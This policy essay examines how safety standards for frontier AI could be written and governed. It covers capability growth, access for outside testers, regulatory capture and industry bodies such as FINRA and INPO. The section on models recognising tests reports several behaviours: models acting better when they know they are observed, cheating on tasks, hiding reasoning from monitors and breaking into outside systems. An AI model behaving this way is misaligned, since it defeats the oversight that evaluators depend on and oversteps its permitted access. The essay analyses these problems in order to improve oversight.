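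The small number of frontier developers also helps a regulator. The FDA cleared more than 28,000 devices through 510(k) in a decade and had to review each one quickly. A frontier AI regulator might face a few dozen important models a year and could spend weeks on each. However, the same few developers employ many of the people who know how to test these models, so an agency or committee that needs experts has to recruit from the firms it is supposed to restrain.

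A car's lane-keeping system has one task, but a single AI model may tutor a child, write a bank's software and advise a chemist, and no single pass mark covers all three uses. This is a reason against precise rules, whoever writes them, but it is a weaker reason for catastrophic risks, because a standard on pathogens doesn't need to cover tutoring.

Harm from frontier AI could also spread much further. A faulty pacemaker endangers the patient who has it, and a robotaxi endangers people on nearby streets, but a pathogen designed with a model's help could kill people in countries where nobody uses the model. Those people can't protect themselves by choosing a safer product, so market pressure gives the developer too little reason to be careful. They can't vote out the developer's home government either, which is one of the better arguments for international standards.

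Waymo could show that its cars were safer than human drivers because people crash often enough to provide a benchmark. Nobody has a comparable record of pandemics caused with AI. Device regulators learned to keep monitoring products after approval, which works when early faults harm only a few patients and the maker can recall the remaining devices. That approach would work poorly for an AI model whose first serious failure might kill thousands. The lack of accidents therefore strengthens the case for checks before release, but also makes it harder to decide how strict they should be.

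Finally, AI models behave less predictably than older software and change from one version to the next. DO-178, the standard for aircraft software, requires developers to trace and test every function. Levy and Perl report that no commercial airliner has crashed because of a failure in software certified under it. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, show the limits of that record. The flight-control software met its specification, but the specification let one faulty sensor cause the software to push the nose down. DO-178 suits code that does the same thing every time, and language models are much less consistent. Levy and Perl cite research in which trivial changes to the wording of harmful requests made leading models switch between refusing and complying 5% to 20% of the time. A new version may change those answers again, which favours whoever can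 retest fastest, for now the developer.

### How far AI moves during drafting

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that AI's "time horizon" on largely software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. They work at METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Over *t* months,

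growth = 2^(*t* ÷ 3.6).

That gives about 1.3-fold growth in six weeks, tenfold in a year and a thousandfold in three years. The last column below uses the slow end of METR's earlier long-run estimate, a doubling every six to seven months.

| Drafting process | Time taken | Growth if doubling takes 3.6 months | Growth if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision of Anthropic's policy, 2026 | About 5 weeks on average | 1.2-fold | 1.1-fold |
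| Safety chapter of the EU code | 9 months | 5.7-fold | 2.4-fold |
| UL 4600, from public draft to first edition | 13 months | 12-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Average ISO standard | 3 years | 1,000-fold | 35-fold |

Under either assumption, a company can more or less keep up, but an international committee falls far behind. Suppose a committee had begun an ordinary three-year project in March 2025, when the best model's time horizon was about an hour. By November 2026, public models were reaching time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and the committee would still have had 16 months of work left.

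The thousandfold figure deserves little trust. Multiplying 27 hours by 1,000 gives about 13 years of full-time work, far longer than any of METR's tasks. METR (2026) called speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught", partly because its tasks are self-contained while most human projects of that length need collaboration. Small errors in the doubling time also compound. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumptions about how long people take on the tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But a 10% error either way in a 3.6-month doubling time would put growth over three years anywhere from about 550-fold to 2,200-fold.

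Estimates for individual models are even rougher. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published in March 2026 by METR researcher Cotra (2026), gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Horizons also vary by subject, and METR found them to be 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen.

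The technology writer Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's measure with data OpenAI and Google released on real work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, and from June to October OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than the extrapolations. Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks favouring tasks a computer can mark, while real work is messier. METR has made a similar point about its own tasks.

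This is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon replace whole research departments. It is less reassuring for people who write safety standards, because an employer needs a system that works nearly every time, while an attacker can often just try again. If an attack succeeds half the time and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 97%. Hacking also resembles METR's tasks fairly closely, unlike making a biological weapon, which still requires someone to do laboratory work. The speed comparison therefore matters most for standards on cyberattacks and automated AI research.

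### Why a named test ages first

METR's tasks show how quickly a test can become outdated. METR published its first time-horizon study in March 2025, and a year later Cotra described the benchmark as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models solved so much of it that their scores no longer distinguished them well. By November METR had added harder tasks. A standard that named the original tasks would have needed replacing in less than half the time an ISO committee takes, on average, to write one.

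A standard that sets an outcome lasts longer. A rule that no AI agent may reach a computer outside the test environment would make as much sense for a model in 2030 as for one in 2026. A standard that sets a process can also last. It might require a team that doesn't report to the product's managers to attack each model with the best methods known at the time, and those methods would improve without anyone amending the standard.

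The drawback is that somebody still has to choose each year's test attacks and decide how many successful ones are too many. ISO/IEC 42001 has stayed relevant partly because it sets so few requirements for the model itself. A standard could be both durable and strict if its main text stated the required outcome and an annex with an expiry date listed the current tests, but someone competent would have to be available to update the annex.

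### Who can run the tests?

Outside testers often depend on what developers let them see. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, a company grants access at its own discretion, under a confidentiality agreement and for one release at a time.

METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) explains that when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before release in 2025, it relied partly on OpenAI's answers to a checklist for assurance that its results weren't misleading. METR got much deeper access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on the redacted material. That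 is a decent arrangement for two private parties, but readers can't check the conclusions.

Public testing bodies have different weaknesses. The American centre, CAISI, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) described it as "tiny", with no permanent leader, and said it had stopped publishing its research. In June the administration had reportedly told it to stop releasing reports on what leading models can do, according to Hsiao's *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) said the centre's officials have also been asked to report informally to a White House office. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a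 bill, advanced by a House committee in June, that would put the centre into law and authorise its funding. Putting it into law would make it harder for a president to reshape.

The centre gets some of its tests from companies. In October the data firm Scale published DualChem, a benchmark it developed with the centre to help agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026)). This is a sensible way to get scarce expertise, but Meta, which builds large AI models itself, bought 49% of Scale in 2025.

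The EU's AI Office has the legal power to demand access, but few people to use it. The unit responsible has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The office still moved quickly, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). But the requests went to more than 30 providers, so the unit has only about one official per provider. Eight think tanks have asked the Commission to increase the staff to 160 by 2030 (AI Founders, 2026, *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků*).

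Britain's AI Security Institute, by contrast, had more than 100 technical staff by 2025. Its researchers have drafted templates for frontier safety cases, including one for arguing that a model can't carry out serious cyberattacks. But its access to models has depended on agreements with the companies. None of the three public bodies combines a large technical staff with a firm legal right to test models.

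AI is unlikely to make up for the shortage of experts soon. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### When the model knows it is a test

More staff would not solve the measurement problem, because even experts disagree about what a good result shows. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Suppose testers put a model in 100 randomly chosen situations where it could deceive its user, and it never does. They can be 95% confident that it deceives users less than about 3% of the time in such situations. If they learn that the model recognised 90 of the situations as tests, only the other ten provide much evidence of its ordinary behaviour, and the upper limit rises to about 26%.

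Testers can check a model's written reasoning for signs that it knows it is being tested. In 2025 METR used another AI to review GPT-5's reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and it exposed many cases of cheating. But written reasoning is becoming weaker evidence. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows. In November, OpenAI had found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra knew when it was being evaluated.

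A model that thinks it is being tested doesn't always behave better. The Claude models that broke into outside systems in 2026 treated those systems as part of a simulation. A standard that relies on tests therefore needs some evidence of what the model believed during them, and there is no agreed way to get it.

### Do only developers know enough?

Only developers have both the access and the staff to write the standards. That is a strong argument for having them draft tests in the next year or two, but much of their advantage comes from rules that could change. A legislature could give outside testers the right to examine models, and METR's work at Anthropic shows that outsiders can use such access. Expertise is harder to transfer, though NIST built up its team of cryptographers after the Dual_EC_DRBG affair. Developers also failed to keep their hacking tests off the internet, despite their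 knowledge.

### Can a requirement create the science?

Advocates of compulsory standards argue that aviation, medicines and nuclear power had no mature safety science when regulation began, and that the science developed because companies couldn't sell a product without it. They conclude that AI regulation shouldn't wait for better tests, because regulation would push companies to develop them.

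Medicines support the argument best. After a toxic syrup killed more than 100 Americans in 1937, Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, it also required "adequate and well-controlled" studies showing that they worked. The 1962 law made rigorous trials routine and exposed how little companies had known. By 1984 the FDA had reviewed 3,443 older products and found 1,051 of them ineffective. But the method predated the law. British researchers had published a randomised trial of the antibiotic streptomycin in 1948.

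Aviation regulators relied heavily on accidents to improve their rules. The Comet, the first jet airliner, had official approval when two broke up in the air in early 1954. Engineers at a British government laboratory put a Comet in a water tank and raised and lowered the cabin pressure until the cabin split, after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights. The manufacturer had met the requirement with a test section that lasted about 18,000 cycles, but the laboratory found that an earlier high-pressure test had strengthened the metal and made the result misleading. Regulators then rewrote the rules on metal fatigue.

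Accidents also supplied aviation's best-known number. Regulators saw that airliners had about one serious accident per million flight-hours and that aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. They assumed that an aircraft had about 100 ways to fail catastrophically, so

1 in 1,000,000 × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000

became the limit for each. Frontier AI has nothing to put in the first place in that sum, and it would be unacceptable to wait for enough disasters to provide it.

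So the advocates are about half right. Requirements made companies use and pay for methods that researchers had already begun to develop, but didn't reliably produce a method where none existed. Trials of whether a model helps novices with laboratory tasks are already feasible, and a legal requirement would probably make them larger and better. Methods for detecting a model that hides its intentions are much less mature, and a company required to detect one might just write a confident report without reliable evidence. As a partial remedy, Feakins and colleagues suggest requiring evidence from the whole development process. They argue that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made during development, not because test flights don't crash.

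It also matters who bears the burden when the science is missing. Under the 1962 law, a company without good trials couldn't sell its new drug. When Europe lacked standards for high-risk AI, legislators postponed the duties, and companies could keep selling their systems.

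## Who can capture each process, and who has the right to set acceptable risk?

The EU postponed its requirements for high-risk AI, which helped the companies that would have had to follow them. An influential theory of regulation predicts this kind of result, but the benefit to these companies doesn't prove that they caused the delay.

### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. He reasoned that the companies that gain from a rule have more reason to pay attention to it than the many people who each lose a little. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule is worth $100 million a year to each of five companies and costs 250 million people $2 each. Each company can afford full-time lobbyists, but hardly anyone else would spend an afternoon fighting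 the rule to save $2. Stigler also expected industries to seek strict rules when these kept out competitors. He noted that the American airline regulator had not let a new trunk airline start since 1938.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and those companies know much more than officials. Officials who recognise this ask for help from experts, who often work for the companies.

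*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, argues that people diagnose capture too readily. It defines capture as an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly directing regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone alleging capture therefore has to say what the public interest required, and show that policy moved away from it and that the industry sought and plausibly caused the change. The book also distinguishes strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where regulation still helps but less than it should.

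This is a demanding test. A weak law can be an honest mistake, and a lobbyist can be right, or can lose.

### Developers and the laws they influence

The test barely applies to a company's own safety framework, because the framework has no independent author to capture. Anthropic clearly made its own decision to drop its promise to pause, so people disagree only about whether that decision harmed the public. Capture becomes a question when companies influence what legislators write.

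*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, draws on 17 interviews with AI policy experts about how AI companies influence policy, held in January and February 2024. The experts were congressional staff, academics and people from think tanks and advocacy groups, and none worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions officials consider, came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academics in ten and control of information in nine. Some experts gave company safety frameworks as an example of agenda-setting, and the laws that later copied those frameworks suggest they were right.

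These counts show how many experts thought a channel mattered, not how well it works. The interviewer had shown them a table of possible channels, which probably prompted some of their answers. Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy.

The interviews cast doubt on Stigler's version of the theory, in which companies use rules against competitors. Only three interviews touched on this, and most interviewees worried that rules would be too weak. One economist said regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. California's law fits that view, since its heaviest requirements don't apply to smaller newcomers.

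California also shows how hard it is to prove capture. Technology companies lobbied against SB 53, and the final text left out a requirement for outside evaluators. Given what happened during the companies' own security tests in 2026, keeping the requirement would probably have served the public interest. But the governor had vetoed a stricter bill the year before, so SB 53's supporters might have dropped the clause without further pressure. If this was capture, it was the weak kind, because Californians still gained incident reports and whistleblower protection.

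Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are more critical in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, describing companies' influence as a threat to the rule of law. They searched news articles published around major AI events and identified 27 patterns of corporate capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. The researchers are open critics of the industry. Their catalogue of news reports can show that companies use a tactic, but not whether the tactic changed a law.

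#### Lobbying, elections and jobs

According to a count cited by Wei and colleagues, the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% in 2023, and industry had hired 85% of them. Companies have since put far more money into elections. The campaign group Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It opposes state AI laws that it considers burdensome. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

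So AI companies wanted different things. Anthropic's donation deserves the same suspicion as its rivals' donations, since a company gains when the law requires what it already does. The money doesn't seem to have had much effect. Transformer, an AI policy publication, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that the industry's campaign groups did poorly in the November midterms, that pro-safety groups did well, and that AI decided few races outside some local ones.

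Job moves between government and industry may matter more than donations, because so few people understand frontier AI. Wei and colleagues describe a top aide to the Senate majority leader who became a policy executive at Microsoft. Cédric O, a former French minister, co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the AI Act that would have exempted it. The European Ombudsman's *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026) describes a complaint by four civil society groups alleging a conflict of interest in the Commission's choice of a special envoy for industrial AI. Contributors to the Carnegie study of SB 53 have gone both to government and to developers. An official who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to stay on good terms with it, but a government that refused to hire anyone from industry would struggle to find people who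 can read a safety case.

### Who sits on Europe's AI committee?

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of who sits on JTC 21, their joint committee on AI standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, tried to reconstruct one in *Bias baked in* (2025). Its researchers searched LinkedIn and other public sources and found 143 people who said they took part or whom others described as taking part.

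| Affiliation | People found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Corporate Europe Observatory's headline figure of 55% combines corporations and consultancies. *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (Kroet, 2025) described the 143 people in the group's sample as the members taking part, which made the sample sound like the whole committee. The Commission put the number of experts at more than 200 at the time. If there were exactly 200, the corporate and consultancy share could have been from 39% to 68%, depending on who the other 57 were. The group saw no reason to expect bias in who reports their membership online, but consultants have a commercial reason to advertise theirs.

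In February 2026 the European Commission told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the committee's experts, citing a questionnaire that the committee's own inclusiveness group had launched in March 2025. A year earlier the Commission had told the campaigners that industry was still the majority. The membership may have changed, but the two surveys could also have classified people differently, with a self-employed consultant counted as industry in one and as independent in the other. Members who care about inclusiveness may also have been more likely to answer the questionnaire.

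A headcount is a poor measure of influence. The campaigners' interviewees said that a multinational can join the national standards body of every country where it has a branch. One described people from seven countries who voiced much the same opinion and all had the same line manager. Another, who worked on a national AI committee, said at most five people there wrote the standards. Most of these interviewees were anonymous, and their accounts are hard to check. The campaigners also reported that Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, although a head of delegation must present the national committee's agreed position.

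However, the European Commission gives grants to four organisations that represent small firms, consumers, workers and environmental groups in standards work. The trade unions' organisation, ETUC, receives about €366,000 a year for all its standards work, not only AI. The small firms' organisation leads the working group that drafts the standards on risk and quality management, which gives it more power than a headcount would suggest. Any stakeholder in a CEN-CENELEC member country can also comment on a draft during the public enquiry without joining a national body (ETUC, *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, 2025).

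#### A failed attempt to import a weaker standard

The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 is a better test of capture than the headcount. An expert who sat on both the international and the European committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that large American technology companies had pushed hard for Europe to adopt it as the AI Act's quality management standard. A Microsoft employee edited both the international text and the corresponding European project. ISO/IEC 42001 treats risk as risk to the organisation, while the Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and rights. The expert said the ISO definition would have let companies balance human rights against profit.

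The Act supplies the statement of the public interest that Carpenter and Moss ask for, and according to anonymous testimony, companies tried to move away from it. They failed because the European Commission, a public authority with the power to reject the text, ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable, and the committee wrote a separate standard, so this was at most attempted capture.

The attempt may still have succeeded in another way. Corporate Europe Observatory says the dispute delayed work on quality management by more than a year, and late standards helped to justify postponing the Act's duties. Some of its interviewees suspected that companies wanted the delay, and one expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed suggested that some companies might be deliberately obstructing standards bodies. Evidence of deliberate obstruction, such as a company memo, would bring the postponement close to meeting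 the full definition of capture. Without such evidence, an unfinished law and a difficult subject explain much of the delay.

### Governments have interests too

Groups outside the AI industry can also steer a regulator. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy writer Dean Ball accepts that regulators tend to defer to companies that know more than they do. But he adds that AI threatens the incomes of lawyers, teachers, doctors, media companies and many others, who could press a central regulator to protect them from competition. For example, a rule that only licensed lawyers may use AI to draft wills might be meant more to protect lawyers' fees than to improve safety.

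The state also has its own interests in economic growth, tax revenue and an advantage over foreign rivals, and its armed forces and intelligence agencies want to use the technology. The NSA's role in Dual_EC_DRBG showed that a public agency can weaken a standard to serve its own mission.

The American government's dispute with Anthropic raises the same concern. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, an extraordinary step against an American supplier. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

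The courts have disagreed. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one supply chain risk designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

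The government has a good argument about legitimacy because, unlike Anthropic, it is elected to decide how the country defends itself. A company that could veto military uses of an important technology would hold a great deal of public power. The appeals court's security concern also has some merit, since an army needs to know that a supplier can't change how a system behaves during an operation.

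The Pentagon could have bought from another supplier, so Anthropic's refusal to sell for certain uses gave it much less power than a veto. Its two conditions worked as a privately written safety standard. The government wanted to buy the product without that standard, and it also had the legal power to punish Anthropic for insisting on it. A defence department judging limits on its own weapons has the same conflict of interest as a developer judging its own model. Other developers now have to consider that a strict rule about military use might harm them beyond the loss of one contract.

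Congress could reduce the conflict by deciding which military uses of AI are acceptable, rather than leaving that to contracts between the buyer and the seller. It could also make an agency that doesn't buy the systems responsible for safety standards. Neither change would stop a president from pressuring the agency.

### Legitimacy from taking part and from good results

A process free of capture could still lack the right to decide how much danger other people must live with. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguishes two grounds for accepting a decision. In his terms, a decision has input legitimacy if the people affected had a say in it, directly or through representatives they can remove. It has output legitimacy if it solves their problem well.

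Most passengers have never heard of the one-in-a-billion limit for aircraft failures, but they accept the risk because airliners rarely crash. AI developers would like similar trust, but aviation earned it through decades of flights with a public safety record. Frontier AI has no comparable record for its rarest and worst dangers, so standards for those dangers have to rely more on public participation.

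Rost uses a related test of whether the people bound by a decision could accept the reasons given for it. A company can meet part of this test by publishing the reasoning behind its framework. The framework fails the test when the crucial reasons are confidential or amount to competitive pressure, which is a reason for the company but not for the people who bear the risk.

#### May experts choose the number?

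Suppose a panel of experts concludes that a new model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that kills 10 million people, which is 1,000 expected deaths a year. The panel also expects the model to save 5,000 lives a year by speeding up medical research, so it approves the model. These figures are invented, but they show which parts of the decision depend on expertise.

The argument for the panel is that someone has to decide, and most people have neither the time nor the training to weigh such probabilities. Societies already let specialists set limits on pollution, radiation and food additives. Unanimous consent is also impossible, since even driving a car imposes some risk on pedestrians who never agreed to it. Refusing the model would leave the 5,000 patients without treatment, which they didn't agree to either.

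Those points justify some kinds of delegation, but not all. When a legislature delegates, it usually tells the specialists what to protect, and it can replace them or change the limit. No one has given a developer's safety team the job of setting that limit. The panel's arithmetic also does not fully settle how much risk is acceptable. The panel treats 10 million deaths at once as equal to 1,000 deaths a year for 10,000 years, although many people would pay much more to avoid the first, which could bring down a society. It also weighs lives saved among patients against deaths among people who may never benefit from the model. Biologists and engineers know no more than anyone else about whether that trade is fair.

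Small risks add up when each company chooses its own tolerance. If five developers each accept an independent 1 in 10,000 risk a year, the public faces a risk of about 1 in 2,000 a year, or roughly 0.5% over a decade. Only a body with authority over all the developers can set a limit on the combined risk.

Experts are entitled to estimate the risk and recommend a limit, but people whom the public can remove from office should choose the limit. Britain's Parliament did so when it required self-driving cars to match careful and competent human drivers. A legislature may well choose badly, and it may set a limit that no test can yet verify, but the people affected could then try to change it. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC, who has long taken part in European standards work, told Corporate Europe Observatory that private bodies can usefully settle technical details but shouldn't decide questions about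 fundamental rights.

### When private standards work as law

European courts have had to decide the legal status of privately written standards that laws rely on. The first case concerned a youth centre in Dublin that cracked when pyrite in the stone under its floors swelled. The contractor, James Elliott Construction, sued the stone's supplier, and the dispute depended partly on a harmonised standard for such stone. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice held that the standard was part of EU law, even though a private body had written it. The Commission had requested the standard, had to monitor its development in detail, and had given it legal effect by publishing a reference to it.

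If the standard is law, people ought to be able to read it. But standards bodies sell their texts. When two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the European Commission for four standards, mostly on toy safety, it refused because of copyright. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that an overriding public interest required disclosure.

Corporate Europe Observatory argued that, under the same principles, the drafting of AI standards should be public, including the names of experts' employers, the clients of consultants and the minutes of meetings. The European Commission disagreed, arguing that a draft isn't law, because a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, and that releasing preparatory papers would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests. The Commission also said it couldn't see experts' employers on the committee's online platform,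 which shows only the national body that appointed them.

The European Ombudsman wrote to the Commission in April 2026 that the court had taken no position on minutes or lists of participants (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). The Ombudsman eventually found no maladministration (summarised in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026), concluding that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them and is working to involve civil society. But the Ombudsman encouraged the Commission to press standards bodies for more openness.

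A job applicant can read the standard that governs the hiring software but can't find out who employed the people who wrote it. The European Commission's review is a safeguard. The Commission has seven officials following the committee, and in February 2025 about a dozen reviewed every draft and found several problems. National governments and the European Parliament can also object after a standard takes effect. But reviewers see only the options left in the draft. Knowing who argued against a stricter test would help the public judge whether the reasons were technical.

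Neither ruling applies to a developer's safety framework, because the Commission doesn't request or approve one. California's law at least requires the companies it covers to publish theirs.

### What the public wants, and which public

Polls show some public support for all three sources, but little for companies acting alone. In a 2025 survey of American adults by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology think tank, 54% said the government should make safety rules for AI companies and 53% said companies should work together on a shared set. Only 16% wanted each company to write its own. Respondents could choose more than one answer, so the first two groups overlap. Few will have had consensus bodies such as ISO in mind when they endorsed shared rules.

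People can want the government to make the rules without trusting it to do so. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that 62% of American adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. A poll can't settle a technical question or replace a vote, and answers vary with the wording. But these results make it hard for developers to claim that the public has tacitly accepted their frameworks.

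Americans are also a small part of the public at risk. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN's advisory body on AI, found that 118 countries, mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America, belonged to none of seven prominent international initiatives on AI governance. Even the public enquiry on a European standard is open only to those with a stake in a member country.

ISO has the best formal claim to set acceptable risk, since a small country's national body has the same single vote as America's. But the vote is worth less to a country that can't pay an expert to follow the drafting, because it could vote against a finished text but would struggle to write a better one. The campaigners' sources described the international AI committee as even more dominated by large technology companies than the European one.

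A country could instead rely on a foreign regulator it trusts. In another Pew survey, *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), a median of 53% of adults across 25 countries trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. The EU can protect people outside its borders when a company makes one safer model for every market, but the EU has no duty to consult them about how much risk they should bear. Developers' home governments could share test results with other countries and hear their objections before a release, but the European and American laws give foreign governments no right to either.

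## Would an industry body under government supervision do better?

Developers know the most about frontier models, while public authorities have the better claim to decide how much danger people should bear. A self-regulatory organisation is meant to combine the industry's knowledge with public authority. Its members run and fund it, it sets and enforces rules for them, and in some industries a public regulator supervises it. NERC is an organisation of this kind for the American power grid. In 2026 several AI companies proposed a similar body for frontier AI, based on the one that polices stockbrokers.

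### How FINRA polices stockbrokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit organisation that relies on its members' fees. As Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains, FINRA writes and enforces rules for Wall Street, watches trading for manipulation, licenses staff and resolves disputes. Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join. A firm that FINRA expels has no rival body to join, so it can no longer trade securities for the public.

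The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the public regulator of securities markets, supervises FINRA. When FINRA wants to change a rule, the SEC normally publishes the proposal for comment and then has 45 days to decide, or up to 240 if it needs longer. It can also rewrite FINRA's rules itself, a power that FERC lacks over NERC.

If a broker puts a retired couple's savings into a risky fund without asking whether they can afford to lose the money, FINRA can demand the firm's records, fine the firm and bar the broker from the industry. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably couldn't expel the brokerage Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the case. The Constitution limits how much power a private body such as FINRA can have without government control. A private AI body that could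 block a model would probably face the same limit.

Critics of FINRA think it is too lenient. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Brad Bennett, FINRA's former enforcement chief, who believes some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply. Suppose, with invented figures, that full compliance costs a firm $20 million a year, while FINRA catches it once every five years and fines it $10 million. The fines average $2 million a year, a tenth of the cost of complying. The threat of expulsion would change this calculation only if the firm believed FINRA would carry it out, and an AI body would find it as hard to expel Google as FINRA would to expel a large brokerage.

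Kahn also cites SLCG Economic Consulting, which found that FINRA didn't apply its new "restricted" label for high-risk brokerages to any firm in the first year. SLCG thought at least 13 firms deserved it. SLCG advises law firms in securities cases and used only public information, so its count is open to dispute, but it is still surprising that FINRA labeled none.

The history of FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), gives better evidence that an industry body can go easy on its members and that a government supervisor can correct this. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that dealers in many leading Nasdaq shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, such as $10⅛. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. The SEC investigated and in 1996 censured NASD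 for failing to police the dealers, who had too much influence over the organisation. NASD had to make its regulatory arm more independent and spend an extra $100 million on enforcement over five years.

Two outsiders could spot that problem because share prices are public, but nobody outside an AI company can look up how its models behave in internal tests.

### How nuclear operators police one another

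In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, but they found the fault in time. Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had a reactor from the same manufacturer, but its operators never learned the lesson. In March 1979 a valve stuck open there too, the operators made the same mistake, and about half the reactor core melted.

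After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission told the US nuclear industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which collects reports of faults and warns every plant about them. Its teams, which include engineers from other utilities, also inspect each plant about every two years and grade it.

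The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) can't fine anyone or close a plant. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the legal scholar Joseph Rees, describes how it relied on embarrassment instead. At a yearly meeting, the chief executives saw one another's grades on a screen. The book's title refers to the industry's belief that a serious accident at one plant could shut down every plant.

Embarrassment wasn't always enough to make owners fix their plants. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the owner made serious changes only after the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), shut the plant in March 1987. The NRC had learned that operators had been sleeping on duty. After the shutdown, INPO's president sent the owner's board a scathing assessment, and the company's two top executives left within months.

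Insurance also gave the utilities a reason to care about each other's plants. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, the operator of every reactor can owe more than $150 million after a serious accident at any American plant. A mutual insurer owned by the utilities requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums, so a badly run plant costs more to insure even if it never has an accident.

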